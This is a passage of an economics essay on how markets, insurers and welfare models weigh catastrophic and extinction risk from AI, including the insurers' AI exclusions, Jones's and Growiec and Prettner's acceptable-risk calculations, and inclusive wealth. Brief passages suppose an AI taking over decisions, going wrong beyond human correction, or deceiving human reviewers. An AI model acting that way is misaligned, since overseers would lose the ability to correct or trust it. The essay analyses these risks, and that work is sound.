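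Other economists doubt that faster growth would raise interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by Caleb Maresca, in whose model growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. Andrews and Farboodi explain how this can happen. The gains go to people who own shares and other risky assets, while the households whose saving sets the price of safe bonds expect to consume less. Those households save more, which lowers the interest rate.

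Fear, as well as optimism, could raise the price of AI shares. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), which AI agents wrote except for its preface, models investors who worry that AI will take away their income. They buy AI shares as insurance, because the shares should do well if that happens. And if people gradually lost control of society while companies kept earning record profits, shareholders might see no sign of trouble.

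I think long-term interest rates are some evidence against imminent explosive growth, but almost no evidence that extinction risk is small.

### What insurers are doing

Insurers have to set premiums, so insurance might give a clearer price for catastrophic AI risk than shares or bonds do. But most of the recent news is about what insurers are choosing not to cover.

Verisk, a company that writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (such as defamation) from a business's general liability policy if generative AI caused the harm. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reports that the definition of generative AI includes any trained model that can create text,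 images, audio, video or code.

The insurer W. R. Berkley went further with an "absolute" exclusion for policies that protect directors and professional firms. The exclusion applies to almost any use or development of AI, and even to a failure to notice that somebody else's content came from AI. Berkley, AIG and Great American have all asked regulators for permission to limit AI claims, according to S&P Global.

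Nobody knows yet how many insurers will use these exclusions. In Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), the lawyer Alana McMullin expects them to spread quickly but thinks some insurers will charge extra for AI risks instead, because broad exclusions could drive customers away. Policies that don't mention AI may cover AI-related losses by default. The law firm Jones Day (2026) notes that cyber or property insurance might pay if, for example, a logistics system that uses AI fails and disrupts a supply chain.

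These exclusions are not evidence that insurers expect a catastrophe, because insurers have good reason to avoid a surge in ordinary claims that their premiums did not allow for. Insurance Journal cites a study that found AI-related lawsuits rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025. Those lawsuits were mostly about issues such as copyright, privacy and discrimination.

Insurers also have reason to avoid losses that hit many customers at once. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer pays about $10 million in a typical year and almost never more than $20 million. If all the customers use the same AI model, and it fails for everyone or no one, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The average is still $10 million a year, but the insurer now needs $1 billion in reserve.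 It may refuse to sell the policy even though each customer's risk is the same.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, from the research institute GovAI, lists this dependence on a few models as one of the main obstacles to insuring AI. Another is that insurers have few past losses from which to estimate future ones, which AI Frontiers calls the core challenge. GovAI describes insurers' current exposure to AI agents as largely unpriced. Some companies, such as the start-up Testudo, plan dedicated AI policies. GovAI thinks the industry could offer billions of dollars in cover by 2030 if insurers work together, though a $5 billion policy would cover only a thousandth of the losses from a $5 trillion disaster.

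AI developers have little reason to ask for more. A fair premium for full cover against the disaster in the earlier example would be $5 billion. Without insurance, the shareholders' expected loss is only $0.5 billion, so nine-tenths of the premium would cover harm they would never have had to pay for. Shavell showed that such a company may sensibly buy no insurance. He also found that insurance makes companies more careful only if the insurer can check their precautions and charge less for good ones. If it can't, insured companies may become less careful.

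AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests that developers sponsor catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and other natural disasters. Investors might put up $500 million and receive a high yield, but lose their money if a disaster defined in the contract occurs. If they accepted 3% a year above the safe interest rate, they would probably think the yearly chance of that disaster was below 3%, since investors usually want to be paid more than their expected loss.

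That would be useful information about medium-sized disasters. A bond that defaulted only after extinction, though, should pay no more than a safe one.

### The comparison with nuclear power

When possible losses are too large for insurers, a government may limit an industry's liability, as the United States has done for nuclear power since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The operator of a large reactor site must buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all the country's roughly 95 large reactors must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor. Together the two layers provide about $16 billion. Beyond that, the industry's liability ends and Congress decides what to do.

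Sixteen billion dollars would cover only a small part of the costs of a very bad accident. The Japanese government has estimated the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster at more than 20 trillion yen, well over $100 billion.

The nuclear pool gives each owner a financial reason to care about safety at other companies' reactors. An AI version might do the same, and Trout favours something like it, a specialised insurer that a few large developers own together. But if five developers each promised $10 billion, they would cover 1% of a $5 trillion loss. They would also have much less experience to draw on than the nuclear industry, whose reactors are fairly similar and change slowly.

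A nuclear operator's premium reflects the chance of losses up to $500 million. There is no market price for the part of a loss above $16 billion, whether the chance of such an accident is one in a thousand or one in a billion. The lack of insurance above that amount therefore doesn't prove that nuclear power is too dangerous, just as AI exclusions in insurance policies don't prove that a catastrophe is coming.

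## Weighing growth against the chance of survival

Markets don't put a usable price on extinction, so economists have to find their own way to compare it with growth. A common method is to add up the wellbeing people can expect in each future year, weighted by the probability that humanity survives until then. Leigh uses this total, called survival-weighted welfare, in his Australian Treasury lecture.

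### How the formula works

The calculation needs utility, a discount rate and a probability of survival. Utility, u, is people's wellbeing from a year's consumption, and it rises more slowly as they get richer. Discounting reduces the weight of later years at a rate ρ, the pure time preference that also appears in the rule for interest rates. The survival term is 1 while humanity exists and 0 after extinction, so its average for any future year is the probability of surviving until then.

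If consumption stays the same and the hazard rate is a constant δ, the total over all future years is

W = u / (ρ + δ)

A hazard therefore lowers W exactly as extra impatience would. With ρ at 1% and δ at 0.2%, discounting reduces the weight of a year of wellbeing fifty years from now to 61% of a year today, and the 90% chance that anyone will be alive to enjoy it reduces that to 55%.

Economists usually calculate u from the value of a statistical life. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) starts from about $10 million for a 40-year-old American with 40 years left, or $250,000 a year. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years' consumption, and u is 6 on a scale where being dead counts as zero.

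In Leigh's example, a society doubles both its GDP and its extinction risk. If consumption doubles along with GDP, and utility is logarithmic, so that every doubling of consumption adds 0.69, then utility rises from 6 to 6.69, or by about 12%.

| Yearly hazard, before and after | W before | W after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% → 0.04% | 588 | 644 |
| 0.13% → 0.26% | 531 | 531 |
| 0.2% → 0.4% | 500 | 478 |
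| 1% → 2% | 300 | 223 |

GDP doubles in every row, but people are better off only in the first. Doubling a hazard of 0.02% a year cuts the value of the future by 2%, which is less than the 12% gain from consumption, but doubling a hazard of 0.2% cuts it by 14%. The break-even starting hazard of 0.13% a year is close to the 0.18% implied by Ord's estimate, so a modest disagreement about the hazard could reverse the answer.

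The break-even hazard also depends on the discount rate, and in this example it is always about 13% of ρ. At a discount rate of 3%, doubling the hazard is therefore worthwhile if it starts below 0.39%. With no discounting, it is never worthwhile, because doubling the hazard halves the expected length of the future. Leigh notes that economists often discount at 3 to 5%, which he thinks makes sense for income but not for lives, since a 5% rate implies that Christopher Columbus was worth more than all 8 billion people alive today.

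W includes people who have not been born. Some philosophers hold "person-affecting" views, on which an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and people who never exist lose nothing. Someone with this view can exclude future generations by adding the ordinary death rate to ρ. If 1% of people die each year, the break-even hazard rises from 0.13% to 0.26%. Extinction still matters a great deal on this view because it would kill everyone alive.

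### How much risk faster growth is worth

Jones, an economist at Stanford, imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year for as long as it runs, but that could also kill everyone. Running it for another year makes everybody 10% richer from then on. The cost is the hazard rate multiplied by v, the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. It is worth continuing as long as

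δ × v < 10%

Suppose AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% annual risk of extinction. Let v be the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Today v is 6, so the risk is as bad as losing 6% of consumption each year. The growth outweighs that loss, and people should switch the AI on. As they get richer, v rises, and they should switch the AI off when v reaches 10, because the risk then offsets the growth. Under log utility v rises so slowly that they should run the AI for 40 years. By then consumption would be 55 times higher, and they would have taken a one-in-three chance of extinction.

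If the hazard is 2% a year, the loss starts at 12% and the best policy is never to switch AI on. At 1%, the best policy is to use AI for 40 years. Jones made up both rates for illustration. The difference is worrying because nobody can measure the hazard precisely enough to tell 1% from 2%.

The shape of the utility curve matters just as much. Log utility assumes that θ, the term in the interest-rate rule for how quickly an extra dollar loses value as consumption rises, is 1. If θ is 2 and c is consumption as a multiple of today's level, Jones's assumptions make utility 7 − 1/c. Utility is 6 today and stays below 7 however rich people become. In this case, people should stop after four and a half years, when consumption is 57% higher and they have taken a total risk of 4%.

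Jones also considers a permanent choice between consumption growth of 2% a year without AI and 10% a year forever with it. Choosing AI carries a one-time risk, at the start, that everyone dies. The table gives the highest risk worth accepting.

| What AI brings if people survive | θ just above 1 | θ = 2 | θ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Unlimited consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
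| 10% growth, and death rates halve | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

In slides for a later talk, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025), Jones gives the limit for a θ of 2 or 3 as "2% or less", but that figure is correct only for a θ of 3.

Unlimited consumption adds little when θ is 2 or 3 because utility is already close to its maximum. Longer lives add far more. In the last row, the yearly death rate falls from 1% to 0.5%, so life expectancy rises from 100 years to 200. Jones discounts at 1% a year on top of the death rate, so the total discount rate falls from 2% to 1.5%, which makes the future a third more valuable. Even if AI did nothing for growth, people should accept up to a 25% chance of losing that future.

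This result depends on treating a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Each person faces the same risk either way, but only the first could leave no survivors to have children or rebuild. Jones acknowledges that many people see a difference, and that accounting for it could lower the limits.

Caring more about future generations doesn't necessarily lower the acceptable risk. When Jones reduces the discount rate in the case with unlimited consumption and halved death rates, the acceptable risk rises above 90%, even if θ is 3. This is because future people would also live longer, and with the same birth rate, there would be many more of them. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births each year, doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50%. These figures would persuade only someone who thinks a world with twice as many people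 is twice as good.

In the simple model with the off switch, the economy doesn't grow without AI, which makes the gamble look better than it is. *‘The AI Dilemma’*, a forum post that extends Jones's paper of the same name, includes ordinary growth of 2% while the AI is off. In the case that changes most, the best length of time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15.

How much risk people should accept also depends on how much they consume. With a θ of 2, an American with average consumption should accept a hazard of up to 1.7% a year for 10% growth. The limit rises to 4% for someone who consumes half as much and falls to 0.8% for someone who consumes twice as much. The people who develop AI are mostly rich, which should make them cautious, but they may also enjoy risk more than most. "They may not have the average person's risk tolerance," Jones says of AI entrepreneurs in *What point do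 we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise*, an article from Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR.

### A much stricter answer

The limit is far lower in *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, revised April 2026). "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes human extinction or something similarly bad. The paper compares a world where people stay in charge and consumption grows by 1.75% a year with one where AI takes over the important decisions and growth reaches 30%.

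With a baseline θ of 1.5 and a discount rate of 3%, they find that society should accept the AI only if the chance of immediate extinction is below 0.28%. If extinction were certain but delayed, society should accept the AI only if extinction came at least 196 years after the takeover. Under log utility, the maximum acceptable chance of immediate extinction rises to 45%.

Growiec and Prettner's 0.28% limit depends more on how they value life than on anything about AI. Jones chose a utility curve that matched what people pay to avoid risks of death. Growiec and Prettner instead set utility to zero at a minimum level of consumption, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. With a θ of 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption. If we replace that with Jones's figure of six years and change nothing else, the limit rises from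 0.28% to about 16%.

They also estimate what people should pay to remove the risk, using only log utility, which implies that a year of life is worth about 11 years' consumption, a more ordinary value. By their estimate, people should be willing to give up 87.5% of their consumption every year forever to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction.

In an economy growing by 30% a year, consumption increases eightfold in about seven years, so giving up 87.5% of it amounts to getting rich seven years later. The early years would still be miserable, since people would start out living on an eighth of what they consume now. Even with a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a further 1% chance of extinction after fifty years, the payment is at least 10% of consumption a year.

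Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. They may be right, but their figures are for a payment that would remove the entire risk, and no such option exists. To show that a particular budget is too small, we would need to know how much risk another billion dollars would remove.

Another weakness is that economists estimate θ from ordinary decisions, such as how much people save, but the models assume it also describes how people feel about risking human extinction. The authors acknowledge that this is "uncharted territory". Jones's models make the same assumption.

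### How much to spend on safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that somebody will build advanced AI anyway and asks how much to spend on making it safer. He begins with Covid-19, which threatened to kill about 0.3% of people and led Americans to give up nearly 4% of GDP by limiting their economic activity. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large, so similar spending might be reasonable.

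Jones calls the comparison suggestive and doesn't rely on it. Nobody showed that 4% was the right amount for Covid, and the pandemic was fairly short. People also knew that staying at home would reduce infections, whereas nobody knows how much any given amount of spending would reduce the risk from AI.

His main argument uses the $10 million value of life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, which is more than a year's GDP per person of about $85,000. Spread over twenty years, that is roughly 5% of GDP a year. The calculation counts only people alive now, so it doesn't depend on any view about future generations.

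The model then allows for spending that only partly works. In Jones's baseline, there is a 1% risk of extinction at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. He finds that the country should spend 15.8% of GDP a year for the decade, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. He also ran 10 million simulations, varying the risk between 0 and 2% along with other assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, and it was at least 1% in about 65% of the simulations. It was zero in 33%, mostly where the risk was very small or hard to reduce.

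The 15.8% seems too high on Jones's own figures. Spending that much would cost about $134,000 a person over ten years and remove a third of a percentage point of risk, a reduction worth only about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The model appears to measure the value of life in years of consumption but count ten years of spending as one. If we count all ten years, the baseline justifies no spending at a 1% risk. Spending becomes worthwhile only once the risk reaches about 2.4%, and the justified amount is about 8% of GDP a year at a 5% risk. The simulations use the same equation, so they probably overstate the justified spending too.

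The simpler argument from the value of life still works, but it supports large spending only if that spending is effective. In his later slides, Jones suggests a more modest $100 billion a year, which is about a third of 1% of American GDP, or roughly $300 for each American. At $10 million a life, this would be worth paying if each year's money lowered the risk by 0.003 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.997%. There is no good evidence on whether it would. Many people would guess that it could, but Jones's baseline assumptions imply a reduction less than half that size.

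### Several catastrophes at once

Pindyck's point that people can't pay separately to avoid every catastrophe applies to AI too. *Averting Catastrophes* (2015), which he wrote with Ian Martin, shows that society may be worse off if it adopts several measures to prevent catastrophes, even if each is worth its cost on its own.

Suppose two threats each carry a hazard of 0.2% a year, and removing either one would permanently reduce consumption by 35% of today's level. With a discount rate of 1% and a θ of 2, W is 429 if people do nothing and 455 if they remove one threat. If they remove both, consumption falls to 30% of today's level and W falls to 367. Removing either threat alone is worthwhile, but removing both is worse than doing nothing, because losing the second 35% hurts much more than losing the first.

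When removing threats is cheap, removing one can make it more valuable to remove another. If each removal costs only 5% of consumption, the first raises W by 67 and the second raises it by another 93, because people are more likely to survive long enough to benefit from the second once the first threat is gone.

Small safety budgets can therefore be judged more or less separately, but enormous ones have to be weighed together. If a government actually spent Growiec and Prettner's 87.5% of consumption on AI safety, it would have an eighth left for food, hospitals and every other danger, including pandemics and nuclear war.

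### When growth makes people safer

In Leigh's example, growth and risk rise together. Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2026) that faster growth can also lower the total risk humanity faces. Growth creates dangerous technology, but it gives people more resources for protection and more reason to use them.

The reason is that life becomes more valuable as people grow richer. With a θ of 2, a year of life is worth six years' consumption today. After consumption doubles, it is worth 13, so people should be willing to spend more than twice as large a share of their income to remove the same hazard. In the model, as Growiec and Prettner describe it, the hazard rises with consumption but falls as people devote more of their output to safety. It may therefore rise at first and later fall. Jones calls the period in between a "time of perils", when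 people are advanced enough to be in serious danger but not yet rich enough to spend much on avoiding it.

Faster growth could shorten the dangerous period. Suppose the chance of extinction is 0.5% a year until output reaches about seven times its present level. At 2% growth that takes 100 years, and the total chance of extinction over that time is 39%. At 4% growth it takes 50 years, and the total chance is 22%. An economist who looked only at the yearly chance would miss this benefit.

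Faster growth does not improve the chance of survival if the danger comes from each new invention instead of each passing year. If people make ten discoveries, each with a 3% chance of killing everyone, the total risk is 26% however quickly they make them. And if hurrying leaves less time to test each discovery, faster growth raises the risk.

AI probably poses both a continuing risk and a one-time risk. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon is a risk every year until defences improve, so developing better defences sooner would reduce the total risk. The first AI able to take over a government is more like a single dangerous discovery. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument is more convincing for the first case, and Jones's one-time gamble describes the second.

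Their result that growth can make people safer also depends on people spending more on protection as they get richer. In their model, people can avoid extinction only if the share of output they consume falls towards zero fast enough. Leigh doubts that this will happen by itself, because companies profit more from capability than from safety.

### Whether extinction is a special case

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only extinction would prevent all later generations from existing. Many people have concluded that donors who care about the distant future should give priority to preventing extinction.

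That conclusion assumes that the population would recover from anything less. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, tested this assumption against standard economic models of how many children people have. It holds in Thomas Malthus's model, where natural resources limit the population. After a disaster, each survivor has more land and can support more children, so the population recovers. But economists don't think this model describes modern families, who have had fewer children as they have become richer.

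In other models the loss may be permanent. If social norms determine family size and half of all people die, the survivors will keep having families of the usual size, and the population will stay at half the size it would otherwise have been. In another model, wages may rise when workers are scarce, which makes it more expensive to take time off to raise children. In one version of that model, any disaster that kills more than about 13% of people eventually reduces the population by an even larger percentage.

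Alexandrie and Eden then compare the value of preventing different disasters, assuming that governments already spend sensibly to protect people alive today. Under that assumption, extra money does the most long-term good where the percentage of future lives lost is highest relative to the percentage of present lives lost. Extinction would eliminate 100% of both, and a nuclear war that permanently halved the population and its stock of buildings and machines would eliminate 50% of both. The ratio is 1 in each case, so extra money spent preventing the war does as much long-term good as extra money spent preventing extinction.

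They calculate that giving people malaria nets, together with about $40,000 of capital for each life saved, could do more long-term good than preventing extinction through biosecurity, based on a published estimate for the latter. They warn against taking this literally, because the result depends on today's patterns of family life continuing almost indefinitely.

I would put more weight on the possibility that governments neglect extinction in particular, as Leigh argues. If they do, the assumption of sensible spending fails, and there may still be cheap ways to reduce the risk of extinction. But Alexandrie and Eden do weaken the case for ignoring every disaster that leaves survivors. They don't dispute that reducing extinction risk is worthwhile, and their argument doesn't affect Jones's calculation for people alive today.

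### How much weight expert estimates can bear

With a θ of 2, the highest existential risk worth accepting in return for 10% growth is 4.9% in Jones's model. The median answer in Grace and colleagues' survey of AI researchers was 5% or 10%, so a government that relied on the survey should refuse AI. It should go ahead if it relied instead on the 0.38% estimate, also listed by Growiec and Prettner, from "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments.

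Individual estimates vary even more. In the same list, the AI researcher Yann LeCun's estimate is below 0.01%, and that of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, is above 95%. In March 2026, the average forecast on Metaculus was a 5% chance that humanity would be extinct or nearly extinct by 2100, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points of that. Forecasters there have some incentive to underestimate the risk, because they won't lose points if the world ends.

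Two people can also give nearly the same p(doom) for different reasons. Growiec and Prettner calculate p(doom) from four probabilities: that advanced AI arrives, that it takes over, that its goals are wrong from the start, and that, if its goals start out right, it later goes wrong and people can't correct it. Someone who puts each at 50% gets a p(doom) of 19%. Someone who is certain that advanced AI will arrive, but gives it a 30% chance of taking over, a 30% chance of starting with the wrong goals and a 50% chance of going wrong later, gets 20%. The first person might want to prevent advanced AI, while the second might mainly want to prevent a takeover. Growiec and Prettner made up these inputs because they knew of no survey that had asked experts for them.

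The survey answers don't fit the economic models very well either. Grace and colleagues asked about long-run outcomes, while Jones's spending model covers a risk within ten years. A 5% risk spread evenly over a century is about 0.5% per decade. The survey also included humanity's permanent loss of power, which people might survive, so it would be wrong to value the whole 5% as a risk of everyone dying.

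Uncertainty about the risk doesn't justify setting it to zero, or make a low estimate a safe choice. Someone who gives equal odds to a risk of 0.1% and a risk of 10% should use the average, about 5%, when making a single decision. But that average depends mostly on the high estimate, which is just as hard to check as the low one. This is a milder form of the problem in Weitzman's dismal theorem, where extreme possibilities dominate the result.

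Spending $100 billion a year for ten years is worthwhile for Americans alive today if it lowers their risk of death by about 0.03 percentage points in total. If the risk over the decade is 0.5%, as the experts estimate, the spending has to remove about 6% of it. If their estimate is ten times too high, the spending has to remove almost 60% of the risk, which is a lot to expect. If it is a hundred times too high, the spending can't be worthwhile on these grounds, even if it removes all the risk. If the estimate is ten times too low, the decade's risk is 5%, and Jones's baseline supports spending about 8% of GDP a year, even counting the cost of all ten years.

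The case for moderate spending can therefore hold even if the risk estimate is fairly far off, provided the spending is at least somewhat effective. The case for refusing AI altogether is more sensitive to the estimate, and replacing the median researcher's figure with the superforecasters' is enough to reverse it. Some decisions don't require a precise probability. If a test costs little and makes a dangerous release less likely, it raises survival-weighted welfare whether the chance of disaster is 0.38% or 5%.

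## Counting safety as part of a nation's wealth

Survival-weighted welfare adds up wellbeing over every future year, which requires a very long forecast. Some economists instead look at the assets a country has today, such as machines, skills and forests. If these assets determine how well people can live later, a change in their value should show whether prospects are improving. The same method could treat safety as an asset, so that a country that grew by taking on more danger would record a loss.

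### How inclusive wealth works

Inclusive wealth is the total of a society's produced, human, natural and other capital, valued at shadow prices. An asset's shadow price is how much one more unit of it would add to future wellbeing, whether or not it has a market price.

Suppose a fishing town has boats worth $1 million, skills worth $4 million, and 2,000 tonnes of fish in its bay. Each tonne left in the water is worth $1,000 to present and future residents, so the fish are worth $2 million, although nobody owns them. One year the town catches so many that the stock falls by 300 tonnes, a loss of $300,000. It uses some of the income from the catch to buy a $100,000 boat and adds $50,000 to the value of its skills through training. The town's output is the highest ever, but its wealth falls by $150,000.

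In general, for small changes,

change in wealth = p₁ΔK₁ + p₂ΔK₂ + …

where ΔK is the change in the amount of an asset and p is its shadow price. The Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta, who helped to develop the theory, explains its central result in the preface to UNEP's *Inclusive Wealth Report 2023* (2023), from the United Nations Environment Programme. Inclusive wealth rises if and only if wellbeing across the generations rises. If it falls, people are living in a way they can't keep up without leaving less for those who come later. Consumption can still dip for a few years without breaking this rule, if later gains make up for it.

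Shadow prices depend on a forecast of how people will use their assets, well or badly. If the town has no fishing rules, an extra tonne of fish left in the bay may be worth little because somebody will soon catch it. Institutions therefore affect inclusive wealth through the prices of other assets, and Dasgupta doesn't count them separately.

*Sustainability and the Measurement of Wealth* (Arrow, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2010) applied the theory to the United States, China, Brazil, India and Venezuela. All except Venezuela maintained their wealth, because gains in human capital made up for the loss of natural resources. "Health capital", the value of people's remaining years of life, was very large compared with other assets. In principle, a higher chance of extinction should reduce health capital, because it shortens everyone's life expectancy. But statisticians calculate life expectancy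 from recent deaths, so they would miss a danger that hasn't killed anyone yet.

### Adjusted net saving

The World Bank also publishes a simpler figure, adjusted net saving, which estimates how much a country adds to its wealth in a year. It equals national saving minus depreciation, plus spending on education, minus the depletion of natural resources and the damage from pollution.

The country in the cyberattack example has a GDP of $1,000 billion, $150 billion of depreciation and $10 billion of oil depletion. If it saves $200 billion, spends $40 billion on education and does $5 billion of damage through pollution, its adjusted net saving is $75 billion. If it saved only $100 billion, with everything else unchanged, its adjusted net saving would be −$25 billion and it would be getting poorer.

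Adjusted net saving uses the ordinary figure for depreciation, so it leaves out the $40 billion of equipment that the attackers destroyed. A full count of the country's assets at the end of the year would include that loss and show a gain of $35 billion instead of $75 billion. Neither figure would have fallen in the years when the power grid was becoming easier to attack.

### The latest estimates

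UNEP estimates that the world's inclusive wealth grew by 49% between 1990 and 2019, while its natural capital shrank by 28%. GDP per person rose in 159 of the 163 countries UNEP studied, but inclusive wealth per person rose in only 92. In at least 67 countries, GDP per person rose while inclusive wealth per person did not.

UNEP reports that global wealth per person fell by 5%. This is hard to reconcile with its other figures, since dividing 49% more wealth among about 45% more people should give a rise of 2 to 3%.

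The World Bank's *The Changing Wealth of Nations 2024* (2024) finds that wealth per person rose 21% between 1995 and 2020. It covers slightly different years and countries, and weights the assets differently. Both organisations find a large decline in renewable natural resources per person, but they disagree on whether the average person has become wealthier.

UNEP acknowledges that it lacks data on several ecosystem services and some mineral reserves. The World Bank counts produced, human and natural capital, plus what a country owns abroad minus what it owes. Neither organization's wealth accounts include protection against nuclear war, engineered pandemics or AI.

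UNEP subtracts damage from carbon emissions in one version of its index. The deduction is largest for countries such as Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Rwanda, which have emitted relatively little. This is correct for a measure of each country's prospects, but it means a country can endanger others without most of the damage counting against its own wealth. The same would be true of a country whose AI companies put the whole world at risk.

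### Making room for risk

Risk can lower the value of an asset that is still working perfectly. An appendix to UNEP's report considers a wetland that supplies a company. As in survival-weighted welfare, the hazard (here, the yearly risk of collapse) works like extra discounting, so the wetland's value is its yearly benefit divided by the sum of the discount rate and the hazard rate. If the benefit is $100 every year until a collapse and the discount rate is 4%, the wetland is worth $2,500 with no hazard, $2,000 with a 1% hazard rate, and $1,667 with a 2% hazard rate.

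However, wealth accounts usually track quantities rather than prices, so that inflation and market swings don't look like real gains and losses. The wetland stays the same size when the hazard rises from 1% to 2%, so the accounts would show no change.

Mäler and Li (2010), in *Measuring sustainability under regime shift uncertainty*, avoid this problem by treating resilience as a separate asset. They define it as the largest shock a system can absorb without flipping into a different state, and they derive a shadow price for it. If the margin of safety shrinks, the accounts record a smaller quantity of that asset, as they would for fish or boats. Accountants then have to avoid counting the same loss again by lowering the price of the wetland.

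### The salinity study

Walker, Pearson and colleagues (2009), in *Incorporating Resilience in the Assessment of Inclusive Wealth*, tried this in the Goulburn-Broken Catchment, a farming region in south-eastern Australia. Farmers there had cleared trees that used to take up rainwater and had added irrigation, so the salty groundwater was rising. Once it comes within about two metres of the surface, the soil draws it upwards and salt ruins the land for decades at least. Land with groundwater three metres down produces as much as land with groundwater twenty metres down, but is in much more danger.

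The researchers measured resilience as the distance between the groundwater and the two-metre threshold. In 1991 the groundwater was three metres down, which left a margin of one metre. By 2001 a drought had increased the margin to 1.5 metres.

They then needed the chance of crossing the threshold. From monthly records going back to 1974, they estimated it as

monthly chance = 0.4583 × e^(−2.75X)

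where X is the margin in metres. This gives 2.9% a month for a margin of one metre and 0.7% for 1.5 metres.

Next they valued the loss, assuming that salt would destroy 90% of the value of vulnerable dairy land and 99% of the value of vulnerable fruit and vegetable land, or about $91 million in total. To price resilience, they calculated how much an extra ten centimetres of margin in 1991 would raise the chance that the land was still healthy in each month of the next 40 years, and multiplied that increase by the monthly loss, discounted at 4% a year.

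If normal rainfall returned after 2001, each ten centimetres was worth $4.6 million, so the extra half-metre was worth $23 million. If the drought continued, it was worth $29 million. Without resilience, the change in wealth was zero, because the researchers held all the other assets constant. (They left out any direct harm that the drought did to farming.)

Walker and colleagues put the $23 million gain at 7% of the region's wealth, but this is too low. In calculating total wealth of $327 million, they mistakenly multiplied the price of fruit and vegetable land by the much larger area of dairy land. With the areas given elsewhere in the paper, total wealth is about $171 million and the gain is about 13%.

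The price of resilience is also very uncertain. The researchers tried two other curves that give the same 2.9% monthly chance at a margin of one metre but fall more slowly as the margin grows. With one of them, the price fell from $4.6 million to $1.8 million. So people who agree on today's risk may still disagree on what more safety is worth, because that also depends on how much the extra safety would reduce the risk.

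The main curve may overstate the danger too. It implies that the land had only about a one-in-seven chance of getting from 1991 to 2001 without crossing the threshold, yet it did. That is only weak evidence against the curve. Walker and colleagues also say nobody should base real decisions on their figures.

They also valued the land at market prices. Buyers were paying as much for vulnerable land as for safe land because they believed pumps had solved the problem. If the buyers were wrong, a wealth account that relied only on market prices would have overvalued the vulnerable land.

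### An AI illustration

The same arithmetic works for AI, shown here with invented numbers. Suppose a country's assets would be worth 1,000 if nothing threatened them, but there is a 1% chance, in total, that an AI catastrophe will permanently destroy 600 of that. The expected loss is 6, so the country's wealth is 994.

Over the next year, output grows by 3% and net investment adds 5 to the country's assets. But its companies release more dangerous models, and the chance of the catastrophe rises to 2%. The expected loss is now 12, so wealth is 1,005 minus 12, or 993. Wealth has fallen by 1 even though output grew and net investment was positive.

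The result depends on how much the risk increases. If the chance rises to only 1.5%, wealth grows by 2. The break-even point is about 1.8%, and estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe differ by far more than that.

The result also depends on whether 1% is the total chance or a yearly hazard rate. If it is a yearly rate that will last indefinitely, the wetland formula applies. At a discount rate of 4%, the 600 of assets at risk provide 24 a year. They are worth 480 with a hazard of 1% and 400 with a hazard of 2%, so the rise in risk lowers their value by 80 instead of 6.

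### What could count as survival capital

In his Australian Treasury lecture, Leigh proposes that societies invest in "survival capital", meaning things that make irreversible collapse less likely, such as monitoring systems, backups, scientific safeguards and international agreements. Unlike Dasgupta, he counts institutions themselves as capital.

He separates extinction risk into two stocks, dangerous capability and defensive capacity. For AI, dangerous capability includes more autonomous models and better tools for cyberattacks, while defensive capacity includes safety research, testing and institutions willing to delay a release. Risk rises when dangerous capability grows much faster than defensive capacity.

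Leigh doesn't give units for either stock. Governments could count some parts of defensive capacity, but each count would miss something important.

| Type of protection | What a government could count | What the count would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Backup power | Days that hospitals can run without the grid | Whether an attack would disable the backups too |
| Biological defence | Share of synthetic DNA orders that sellers screen | Orders from sellers abroad who don't screen |
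| AI testing | Share of new models that outsiders test before release | Dangers that the testers haven't thought of |
| Human control of AI | Share of planted errors that human reviewers catch | Whether a more capable model could deceive them |

Adding up spending on safety would be easier, but it would have the same weakness as measuring a central bank's work on financial stability by what that work costs.

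The Australian researchers could measure the depth of the groundwater in a well, and they knew roughly where the threshold was. AI has no comparable measurement, and nobody knows where its threshold is. *The economics of resilience* (2018), a review of research on ecosystems, also covers thresholds that people can learn about over time and thresholds that move at random. AI is a harder case because its threshold may move as companies release new models. Tests and safeguards designed for one generation of models may not work on the next, so a country could lose much of its survival capital without cutting its safety budget.

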